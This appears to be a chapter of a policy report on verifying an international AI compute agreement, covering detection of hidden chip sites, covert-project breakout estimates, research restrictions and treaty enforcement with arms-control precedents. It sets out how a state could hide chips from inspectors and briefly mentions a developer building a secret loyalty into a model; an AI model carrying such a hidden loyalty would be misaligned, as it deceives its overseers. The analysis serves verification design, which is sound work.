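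A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 130 sites with 16 chips each. Suppose that inspectors visit k of the N possible hosts and always recognise the chips when they see them. Each site escapes with probability 1 − k/N, and all S sites escape with probability of about (1 − k/N)ˢ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 0.05, which gives

k = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/S)) = 235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/130)) ≈ 5,400

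That is 2,700 inspections a year for two years. The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 a year. If penalties are so heavy that a 20% chance of discovery deters cheating, as in an example in the second chapter, 400 inspections over the two years are enough.

Dividing a project among more sites gives inspectors more chances to find one. The table, based on Parshall's figures, shows how many sites a run needs and how many inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them within two years.

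| Training run | 16 chips per site | 128 chips per site | 2,048 chips per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 sites, 24,100 inspections | 2 sites, 8,200 inspections | 1 site, 330 inspections |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 sites, 2,650 inspections | 18 sites, 1,630 inspections | 1 site, 330 inspections |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 sites, 270 inspections | 174 sites, 180 inspections | 12 sites, 80 inspections |

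The member state's 20,000 chips belong in the bottom row, where inspectors do well whatever the size of the sites. Inspectors who don't know the size need about 800 inspections a year to cover every possibility. The numbers also depend on the cheating party ignoring the MIRI draft's limit of 1,280 GB of memory per cluster. If it obeyed the limit, each site could hold only a smaller model, which would need much more training to perform as well, and the largest run would take almost 34,000 sites.

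The main problem with random inspections is small runs. Inspections could deter a project with 20,000 chips but could not enforce the MIRI draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a size that Parshall's tables leave out. At the speed Parshall assumes, two sites with 16 chips each could finish such a run within two years. The same formula then gives 182,000 visits, or 91,000 a year, which is three times as many as OSHA carries out.

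Even for the larger runs, the estimates are optimistic. Parshall tested a very simple version of the one-fifth rule on 804 real meters, flagging any whose monthly consumption rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. The test missed 17% to 26% of the added chips that it should have caught, and allowing for these misses nearly doubles the number of random visits. It also flagged 17 meters without any added chips. At that rate, the 1.2 million American accounts large enough to matter would produce about 26,000 false leads. If inspectors also overlook the chips at half of the sites that have them, the number of visits doubles again. Together, the missed meters and overlooked chips raise the number of visits from 2,700 a year to about 10,000.

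Faster sensors higher up the grid might narrow the search. Parshall took the total power flowing into the California Institute of Technology's campus network and subtracted the consumption that downstream meters had recorded. A 26 kW load switching on would be five to seven times as large as the usual fluctuations in the remainder. But the United States has about 200,000 feeder lines, which carry power from substations to customers. One false alarm per line per day would leave utilities with six million alarms a month to deal with.

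The study also leaves out power from private generators and assumes that inspectors can trust the meters.

### Stolen power in British Columbia

Utilities already look for hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year, an average of 97 MW, which is three times what the 20,000 chips would draw. Parshall estimates from police files that the lamps at each site used 20 to 32 kW. That implies 3,000 to 4,800 sites, or perhaps 1,200 to 1,700 if fans and cooling also used a lot of power. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, recorded only 430 to 594 thefts a year before it installed smart meters.

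With the new meters, BC Hydro could compare the power flowing into a part of the grid with the power its customers paid for, and send investigators where the two didn't match. By the end of 2015 it had 9,116 measuring points for this purpose. The utility says its smart-meter programme reduced theft by more than 80%, although most of the decline came before it could compare the two amounts for whole feeder lines.

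This is encouraging, but the method detects only stolen electricity. If a covert project pays for its power, the comparison shows no gap. BC Hydro was also losing about $100 million a year to theft, which gave it a strong reason to investigate. A utility has little reason to report a customer who pays on time unless a regulator tells it what to look for.

### Why the search fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the technical side of enforcement into three tasks: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that aren't monitored. In the eight proposals they compared, including the MIRI draft, they found 15 kinds of measure for controlling monitored chips, 11 for new chips and only eight for hidden ones. Six of the proposals would use satellites to look for hidden sites, and the other two include no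 measures for finding them.

The tasks also differ in what inspectors can do if their preferred methods fail. They can cut the power to a known data centre, and governments can halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. Both options are unattractive but would work. But nobody can switch off a hidden data centre until it is found, and finding one becomes harder as the computing needed to breach the agreement falls.

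| H100-equivalents at one site | Power before extra cooling | Cooling equipment | Where similar loads are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Large hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; everything fits in a 12-metre container | Millions of commercial customers in the United States alone |

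If the computing needed for a given model falls to a third every year, as in the third chapter's example, a project that needs 32 MW today would need 10.7 MW after one year and 3.6 MW after two. Satellites would probably miss a 3.6 MW project even at a single site. If restrictions on research slowed efficiency gains to the 50% a year that Parshall assumes, the project's power needs would take nearly three years to fall to 10 MW. An agreement that limits only hardware could therefore lose its best way of finding hidden sites within about a year.

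Tracking new chips makes this less serious, because hidden capacity then can't grow after the first thorough search. Extra effort may achieve more on the other two tasks, so Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on detection.

### Data centres under the sea

A state might also put its chips underwater, where cameras can't see them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 pods on the seabed. At the same density, the missing 20,000 would fill 15 to 20 pods. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial pods off Hainan. Existing submarine power cables can carry far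 more than the 150 to 200 MW the full cluster would need, and seawater would do most of the cooling.

Repairs are the main obstacle to running a data centre underwater. While Meta was training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Many of these faults need a technician to clean a fibre or plug a connector back in, and a ship would have to lift a sealed pod out of the water before anyone could do that. The operator would need a great deal of spare equipment and would still lose time. Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could run such a data centre, but that doing so would make sense only if the state cared more about secrecy than about cost or speed.

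Underwater data centres are hard to find once they are running. Coastal currents usually spread the heat until the warming at the surface is too small to tell from natural variation, except in shallow, calm water. Their electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 Hz, which an underwater microphone might pick up from 5 to 20 km away. Getting that close usually means entering the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also make the same sound.

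An undersea data centre would be easiest to catch during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has stopped doing so. Few yards can build large pressure vessels, and those yards are well known. Later repair trips would give observers more chances to find the site. Teague and colleagues think a cheat would be more likely to choose a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, which may be easier to detect once it is running but is much easier to build and maintain unnoticed.

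### People who know

Electricians, technicians and landlords may know about a site that no sensor has found. Parshall reports that in 2013, five energy suppliers in Britain got far more of their leads on electricity theft from people than from data analysis. Meter readers supplied 26% of the leads, tip-offs, the police and other sources together supplied 24%, and data analysis supplied only 8%. Better meters have probably raised the share from data analysis since then.

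Distributed training involves more people. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs a technician's visit about once a year, so one or two technicians could look after 130 sites. But each site needs a host. If one person at each host knows what the equipment is for, and each has a 1% chance of telling someone, the chance of a leak is 73% with 130 hosts and practically 100% with 1,300. A government could avoid most of this risk by using four larger sites on its own military bases.

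Rewards encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe three whistleblowers who revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The bank settled for $415 million in 2016, and the three shared $83 million. A state that breaks an AI agreement may never pay a fine, so the other members would have to fund the rewards. They would also have to offer whistleblowers and their families somewhere safe to live.

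A determined government can stop its employees from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, which give each employee a chance to talk without seeking out an inspector. Scher and Thiergart also propose tracking the hundreds or thousands of people with the skills for frontier AI work. If several of them left their jobs around the same time and nobody could say where they had gone, inspectors would have a reason to ask questions. Spies might be more effective than any of these methods, but public information gives little idea of how effective they would be.

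### From the United States to China

Some of these results apply anywhere, because an H100 gives off the same heat in Sichuan as in Texas and satellites pass over both. Parshall's grid results apply less widely, because they mainly concern private cheats in a country whose government wants to catch them. If the Chinese government ran the covert project, it would also control the grid companies that supply the meter readings. Foreign inspectors would then need their own sensors on Chinese power lines, which would reveal a good deal about Chinese factories and military bases. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyse how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement either.

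The numbers would also be different in China, which makes more than half of the world's steel and so probably has many more than fifty industrial sites that could absorb 32 MW. The estimate of 235,000 possible hosts for small sites comes from American surveys. If China had three times as many, inspectors would need to make three times as many visits.

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining gives some idea of what its authorities can find when they want to. In June 2021, Sichuan province ordered the closure of 26 mining projects that the state grid company had identified, and officials in Jiangsu later traced 4,502 internet addresses through their traffic. But University of Cambridge data cited by Parshall showed China with 22% of the world's Bitcoin mining that September, after almost none in August, which Cambridge took as evidence of large-scale underground mining. Outsiders could detect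 this mining only because miners connect to shared pools, which a covert AI project would have no reason to do.

Whistleblowers would face much greater danger in China, where telling foreigners about a secret state project could lead to prosecution for espionage. Random inspections would also be hard to negotiate, as they were in the talks on intermediate-range missiles. If China allowed 100 surprise visits a year and had 235,000 possible hosts, two years of random visits would have a 67% chance of finding at least one of 1,300 small sites, but only about a 10% chance if there were 130 sites. With so few visits, inspectors would do better to go only where a satellite image, a bank record or an informant had given them a reason to look.

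## Estimating what a hidden project could achieve

Hidden chips threaten an agreement if they produce something decisive before the other parties find them and respond. Missing some chips in a search does not by itself mean the agreement has failed. Unused chips do no harm, and a secret model gives its owner no advantage if it is weaker than the models everyone may use. Governments therefore need to compare the time a hidden project would take to produce something decisive, called the breakout time, with the time their searches take. If inspectors usually need three years to find a site, they can stop a project that needs ten years but not one that needs a year.

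Breakout time depends on how many chips the project has and how good its starting models are. It also depends on how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed, how many skilled people the project can recruit, and how much of their work AI can do.

Whether a hidden project could take the lead also depends on everyone else's progress. Under *Plan A*, declared projects keep advancing with far more chips, so a covert project with 100,000 chips would probably stay behind. If the world had dismantled its chip industry instead, a project that size might be the largest AI project anywhere.

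### How many chips would escape

A writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the controls in the institute's draft agreement, but says nobody knows. Some owners would hide chips before the agreement began. Others might buy and modify gaming chips, although inspectors would probably notice. The hidden stock should shrink as chips wear out, but the writer knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

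Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote small parts of the Plan A scenario, reports that the AI Futures Project expects governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so governments would miss 300,000, which is within MIRI's range. But the deal in *Plan A* comes in 2029, when the scenario has a world stock of about 200 million, so they would miss 3 million.

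The AI Futures Project also estimates in more detail what a Chinese effort could obtain if it started diverting chips a year before the deal. The effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's stock without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In 2029 that would be 200,000 to 2.8 million chips, with a median estimate of 1.5 million.

Smuggling provides a rough check on these guesses. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. More chips have probably escaped US controls already than MIRI's writer expects to escape an agreement. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Chinese companies know where their smuggled chips are, and an agreement would require China to declare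 them. But if China had the median number and declared 97% of it, about 20,000 H100-equivalents would still be undeclared.

### Why a year's work might take fourteen

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. In the branch of *Plan A* that follows a Chinese covert project, the agreement takes full effect in early 2030 and superintelligence arrives in about 2044. One reader found this baffling because, without a deal, the scenario has companies reaching superintelligence in 2031. The covert project apparently takes more than ten years to do one year's work, even though it can read everyone else's published research.

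The main reason is computing power. The covert project in that branch has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has 200 million, and about half of them are used for AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project has.

The scenario's full model has more parts, but Gan's assumption that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it gives a similar result. Under this assumption, four times as many chips double the pace. With 1/200 of the racing companies' chips, the project moves at 1/√200, or about 1/14, of their pace, so it takes about 14 years to do what they do in one.

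This estimate depends heavily on the square-root assumption, and also on the size of the hidden stock. The same work would take 200 years if the pace were proportional to computing power, but less than four if doubling the pace took 16 times as many chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no public evidence settles how far computing power limits frontier research. Under the square-root assumption, a year's work would take about six years with 3 million chips, so "more than a decade" fits the branch's 500,000 chips better than it fits the whole 1.5%.

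Another critic worried that a covert project could make a sudden breakthrough. By one common estimate, a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly as many as one H100 chip. If a project with 1.5 million chips worked out how brains learn, it might not need as much computing as frontier projects use. The AI Futures Project replied that there have rarely been big design advances that work with far less computing than the frontier uses.

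Members of the research team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they remain substantially uncertain. They think other countries would very likely detect a hidden project of this size, and they expect lie detectors and better verification to rule out such a project by 2040. They would worry much more about a deal that began after AI had automated most of its own development, because a hidden project would then start with the models that had done so.

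### Slow and fast assumptions for 20,000 chips

The member state's 20,000 H100-equivalents, at 40% of peak speed, perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Suppose that training a decisive model with the methods known when the agreement starts would take 10²⁸ FLOP, a figure used only for illustration because nobody knows the true one. The training run would then last 40 years.

As in Parshall's calculation, the state would do better to wait for better methods, using the chips for experiments in the meantime. If the computing needed falls by a factor of a each year, a run that starts after t years takes 40/aᵗ years. The total, t + 40/aᵗ, is smallest when the run itself lasts 1/ln a years, which gives a breakout time of

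T = (1 + ln(40 × ln a)) / ln a

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of *a* that range from 3 to 60. Parshall assumes a value of 1.5 for a world that restricts research. The table gives the breakout time in years and includes both ends of MIRI's range for the number of hidden chips.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Research restricted (a = 1.5) | Slow estimate (a = 3) | Fast estimate (a = 60) |
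|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 20,000 | 9.3 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 500,000 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

For the state with 20,000 chips, the time needed depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress, ranging from more than nine years at the slow estimate to a year and a half at the fast one. Doubling the chips from 10,000 to 20,000 shortens the project by only about seven months at the slow estimate. With 500,000 chips, the rate matters much less because the project could finish in under two years with the methods it already had.

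These differences determine how good a search has to be. To have a 67% chance of finding the 20,000 chips in time, inspectors need a monthly chance of about 1% if the parties restrict research, 2% at the slow estimate and 6% at the fast one.

Starting from a strong model shortens the time to breakout. If the state has kept a copy of one and needs only a tenth as much computing to improve it, breakout takes 2.3 years under the slow estimate instead of 4.4.

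However, a small project may not benefit from all the progress that researchers measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of the measured gains may come from larger computing budgets rather than a stream of new ideas. Two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older design to the transformer, on which today's language models are built, and a better balance between model size and data. Both help more at larger scales. A project stuck at 20,000 chips might therefore progress at a rate well below 3, even if the published average is higher.

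### Restricting the research itself

The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would limit "Restricted Research", which includes work that makes AI more capable or efficient and work that would undermine verification, such as better methods for distributed training. MIRI's writer admits that there is no precise, workable definition yet. A ban on "making AI more efficient" could cover much ordinary software engineering.

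Limits on chips would not stop this research by themselves. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computation each original paper used. About two-thirds needed less computing power than 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the missing 20,000 chips could perform in five seconds.

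Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the innovations took more computation than the figures show. They also cover only pretraining. But researchers who were short of chips would use them more carefully, and a quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation. The hardware used to develop a typical innovation has roughly doubled each year, and if that continued, the median would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028. A limit of 16 H100s would then stop much more research, though the member state could still run 20 experiments of the median size at once.

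MIRI's draft proposes a list of approved techniques for declared sites. Developers would submit all the code for any training run large enough to need monitoring, and inspectors, probably using automated tools, would check that it contained only known methods. A party that invented a better algorithm at a hidden site then couldn't use it on the much larger monitored clusters without exposing it. The list wouldn't affect what that party did with the chips at the hidden site.

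MIRI would also place auditors inside companies that used to do frontier research. OpenAI, for example, would stop developing stronger models and sell products built on existing ones, while American and Chinese auditors checked that it did nothing else. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI auditor has a harder job, because a researcher can pursue a forbidden idea in a notebook. Scher therefore adds automated reviews of code, monitoring of work computers, and statements signed by several employees that no restricted research is under way. These are three of the 28 measures in Scher's catalogue, many of which would also be useful for political repression.

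Such measures are easier if few people can do the work. The top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. MIRI's writer guesses that if the best 500 stopped, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current pace. At a third of the slow estimate's pace, a in the calculation above would be 3^(1/3), or about 1.44, and the state with 20,000 chips would need about ten years instead of 4.4. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level. But that guess depends on credible enforcement, and a government that runs a covert project won't prosecute its own researchers.

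### When AI does the research

Lists of researchers become less useful as AI takes over their work. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors.

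The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says that humans are still central to AI development (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). A covert project using these agents would probably have needed fewer skilled people than a year earlier, but it would still have needed some to choose the experiments and catch the agents' many failures.

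A hidden data centre could run a very large number of agents. If the member state used half of its 20,000 chips to run a model with 100 billion parameters, at only 10% of peak speed, those chips would produce about 5 million tokens per second. That is enough for 100,000 agents at 50 tokens per second each. A larger model would reduce that number, but the project would still have far more agents than any AI company has researchers. Unlike human researchers, the agents would not expose the project by talking to an inspector or by leaving jobs where someone might notice their absence.

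More agents might not help much, because they would still have to share the remaining chips for their experiments. But if they doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that the computing power needed fell ninefold each year instead of threefold, breakout would take 2.5 years instead of 4.4.

Scher concludes that once AI can do the research, a covert project needs only computing power. Interviews and embedded auditors would then reveal much less about hidden sites. At declared sites, inspectors could restrict chips to approved models, though similar locks on films and music have a poor record. They could also monitor what people ask AI models to do. Software could flag suspicious work without showing customers' conversations to a person, but users might disguise their requests.

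An agreement could also try to stop developers from building models that are good at AI research. Scher suggests, for example, capping code at 5% of a model's training data. This would have been more useful before companies trained the agents that OpenAI now measures. For existing models, the parties would have to keep copies away from unmonitored chips, which depends on security at the companies that hold them. Automation weakens the approved-technique list least, because inspectors check the code for a training run and don't need to know whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

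### Publishing all research

*Plan A* takes the opposite approach to secrecy, with what AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls total research transparency. Nearly everything that any AI researcher can see would be public, including training code, model designs and experimental results. Anyone could also run any experiment that a company's researchers can run. Customer data and the files containing finished models would stay secure.

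In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, a researcher at METR argues for making AI companies' research public. Outside evaluators now have to justify in advance almost every fact they want to publish about a company, so they can easily miss a danger they haven't thought of. If research were public, rival companies' scientists could check whether a developer was following the rules, and it would be harder for the developer to build a secret loyalty into a model. But companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The researcher expects governments to settle for a more limited system that relies on auditors.

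The main objection for enforcement is that a cheat can read the research too. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. Halving the rate at which those ideas spread raises that to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's own research capacity raises it to only 13.3. Gan fitted the model to assumptions from the AI Futures Project and didn't measure how ideas spread, but the results show how much *Plan A* might help a cheat catch up.

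The AI Futures Project proposes slowing algorithmic progress and letting most improvement come from additional chips, which a hidden project can't copy. Regulators would favour improvements in methods that are hard to transfer, such as huge collections of training tasks or techniques that work only at large scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports experiments in which some techniques made small models worse but became more useful as the models grew. Other techniques helped at every scale, and the paper concludes that limits on hardware could not prevent all progress.

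In the online discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic wanted secrecy instead of transparency. Only researchers with security clearances would learn about advanced methods, and Chinese officials would be constantly present in American laboratories, as American officials would be in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and that each could secretly use it. Secrecy would keep such an algorithm from criminals and small companies, but the two governments are the parties best able to hide chips. A third participant preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily, which would also slow algorithmic progress, and thought that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

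The member state with 20,000 chips would gain much more from publication if it had no other access to the leading laboratories than if its officials already worked inside them. In either case, the other parties gain more time by preventing a discovery than by trying to control who hears about it.

### A supervised shadow project

If governments halt frontier research, they will gradually lose track of what a covert project could do. Some people have therefore suggested that international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as they think a violator might have. The authorities would then measure algorithmic progress instead of guessing at it.

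The obvious danger is that the shadow project succeeds. A writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sometimes thinks the proposal amounts to saying that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff", while at other times it seems closer to hiring hackers to test a company's defences. The writer takes no firm position, but notes that if international supervision were enough to make such research safe, the world would not need a halt.

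The Manhattan Project shows the danger of racing a rival that may be far behind. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven much of their haste. The project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. Governments could make the same mistake if they overestimated a shadow project's hidden chip stock. At the slow estimate, a shadow project would take 4.4 years to reach a decisive model with 20,000 chips, but 1.4 years with 500,000. Governments that mistook the smaller stock for the larger might conclude that a rival was close to building one.

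A safer version would measure how quickly small training runs become more efficient, and stop well before models became dangerous. The authorities would then have to extrapolate to larger models, and they could easily underestimate what a covert project with enough chips could do, because some methods help only at large scale.

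## Judging a suspected breach and imposing penalties

Suppose a satellite has photographed an unexplained cooling plant in the member state, and the chip registry shows the gap of 20,000 H100-equivalents. Neither proves a breach, because the plant might belong to a cold store and the gap is within the registry's margin of error. Somebody has to decide whether the state must explain itself, whether inspectors may go in, and what happens if they find the chips. Any covert project would keep running in the meantime.

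### From a suspicion to a finding

Under the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, any member can ask another for an explanation. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the member that asked can request a challenge inspection from the agreement's Executive Council. This is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and acts only if both agree.

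| Step | Who decides | Evidence needed | Time allowed | How a great power can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for explanation | Any member | A concern | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | Give an evasive answer |
| Challenge inspection | US and China jointly | Credible information | No limit for the decision, then 24 hours to grant access | Vote no, or object to the inspectors |
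| Finding of a breach | US and China jointly | Not defined | No limit | Vote no |
| Joint penalty | US and China jointly | A finding | No limit | Vote no, or keep trading with the accused |
| Lifting sanctions | Not defined | Not defined | No limit | Keep its own sanctions in place |

The fixed deadlines add up to six days, which is very fast for diplomacy, but the council itself has no deadline. If the accused state is China or the United States, it votes on its own case. A smaller state is safe if either of them protects it.

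To get around the veto, the draft would give both powers all the inspectors' data to assess for themselves, and would let any member impose sanctions on credible evidence without a vote. A joint finding would still be valuable, because other countries are more likely to join sanctions if the accuser isn't the only judge.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote to stop it, according to *Executive Council*, a page by the OPCW, which implements the convention. The council has 41 members, so a great power would need 30 others to vote with it to stop an inspection. Member countries should first try to resolve doubts by talking, but the article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives them the right to an inspection even if they don't.

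The convention's timetable is slower than the MIRI draft's. Under the rules in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host gets at least 12 hours' notice and must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, so it can have five days to prepare. The missing 20,000 chips would fill about 2,500 servers weighing some 325 tonnes, or fewer than twenty lorry loads. The host doesn't have to start recording the vehicles that leave until 12 hours after the inspectors arrive, so it could have a full day to move the chips before then. The cooling plant and the 32 MW power supply would be much harder to remove.

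A model is easier to remove from a site than the chips. One with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 GB and fits on a memory stick, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may not search people as they leave. The MIRI draft would allow such searches. The convention also lets the host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. These precautions are sensible at a chemical plant, but at a suspected data centre they would hide the evidence inspectors need.

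*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) considers using a challenge inspection after an attack on the town of Douma that killed about 43 people. At the time, no government had ever requested one. Accusers may fear that an inspection will find nothing and make the suspect look innocent. Some officials have worried that the right to request an inspection will stop deterring anyone if nobody uses it.

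The International Atomic Energy Agency's board decides by majority. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China voting against. Majority rule prevents deadlock, but neither the United States nor China is likely to join an AI agreement in which others can outvote it on matters involving its own military sites.

### How much proof is enough

Governments that act on weak evidence may punish an innocent state, and governments that wait for certainty may act too late. Let q be the probability that the breach is real, L the loss if a real breach goes unanswered, and W the damage from acting against an innocent state. Acting is better than waiting if qL > (1 − q)W, or

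q > W / (W + L)

The standard of proof should be higher for responses that would do more harm if the suspicion were wrong. Suppose that failing to respond to a real breach would do 100 units of harm. If a needless inspection would do 5 units, a suspicion of about 5% justifies one. If wrongly stopping chip deliveries would do 25 units, governments should be at least 20% sure of a breach before stopping them. If a wrongful trade embargo would do 100 units, they should be at least 50% sure before imposing one.

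Analysts can combine pieces of evidence by multiplying odds. Suppose that one member state in a hundred runs a covert project, so the odds start at 1 to 99. If a registry gap of this size is three times as common among cheating states as among honest ones, and an unexplained cooling plant is ten times as common, the odds become 30 to 99, a probability of 23%. That justifies an inspection and perhaps a halt to chip deliveries, but not an embargo. The multiplication works only for independent clues, so two reports from the same informant should count once.

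Suppose the state refuses to let inspectors in. If cheats refuse three times as often as honest states with military secrets, the probability that the state is cheating rises to 48%. If officials think honest states hardly ever refuse, and assume that cheats refuse 30 times as often, it rises to 90%. The case for an embargo then depends mostly on a guess about how often honest states refuse.

Finding all 20,000 chips would prove only that the state failed to declare them, and the operator can erase its records in minutes. An agreement could set a moderate penalty for failing to declare chips, which inspectors can prove by counting them, and a much heavier one for forbidden training. Once inspectors found the chips, it would be reasonable to require the state to show what it used them for.

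### What happened in earlier disputes

The United States wrongly guessed that an innocent government in Iraq had stocks of banned weapons. United Nations inspectors returned there in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months without finding any. Iraq was supposed to account for weapons it said it had destroyed years earlier, but it couldn't fully document their destruction. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 without the Security Council's approval, and American investigators later found no stockpiles.

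An honest state with poor chip records could end up in a position similar to Iraq's, since nobody can prove that a country contains no hidden chips. A good chip registry would protect it. Iraq also showed that a great power can act alone even when a deadlocked council withholds its approval.

Governments made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, but secretly built up a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists thought this plausible. A senior scientist from the programme defected to Britain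 in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 13 years after the leak.

Clear evidence doesn't necessarily produce a quick answer. In 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. Soviet officials couldn't deny that the building existed, so they said it was for tracking satellites. They didn't admit the violation until October 1989. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout, and the delay did little harm because the radar never operated.

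The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, collapsed in August 2019 after a dispute over a suspected Russian breach. The United States told Russia in 2013 that it was concerned about a new Russian missile, and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Russia denied it and made its own accusations about American missile-defence launchers. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and the United States didn't want to reveal its intelligence sources. Its NATO allies formally endorsed the accusation only in December 2018. By the time the treaty collapsed, Russia had deployed the missile.

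Iran's 2015 nuclear deal had much better procedures. If Iran objected to a visit to an undeclared site, it had 14 days to reach an agreement with the inspectors. If they failed, a commission of the deal's members had seven days to decide, and Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days. The commission needed only five of its eight votes to require access, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block it.

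Good inspections did not save the Iran nuclear deal once the United States, one of its most powerful members, no longer wanted it. The United States left in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019. Britain, France and Germany started the process for restoring UN sanctions in August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the sanctions returned in September.

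### Time left before breakout

The disputes over the radar, the missile and Iran's enrichment each lasted a little over six years, counting respectively from the first detection, the first private complaint and the first breach of the limits. The previous chapter put the breakout time of a state with 20,000 hidden chips at 1.5 years on the fast estimate, 4.4 on the slow one, and 9.3 if research is restricted. A six-year dispute would end before breakout only if research were restricted and other governments noticed the breach within about three years.

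A treaty with deadlines could be much faster. Five days for an explanation (as in the MIRI draft), 24 for access (as in the Iran deal) and 30 for sanctions to return would total 59 days, about 11% of the fast breakout time. But breakout time is counted from when the state begins its project, not from when somebody notices it. If discovery takes 15 months and the project needs 18, the 59 days leave about one month for the penalty to change the government's mind.

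### Penalties short of force

The usual penalties work by making a government that has broken the agreement want to stop, or by deterring others from doing the same, but none of them directly shuts down a hidden chip.

| Penalty | How soon others can apply it | What the accused loses | What it costs the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending their own compliance | Days | The other side's restraint | The race may resume |
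| Cutting off chips and equipment | Weeks, with growing effect over years | Growth in its legal AI industry | Lost sales, retaliation and a stronger rival chip industry |
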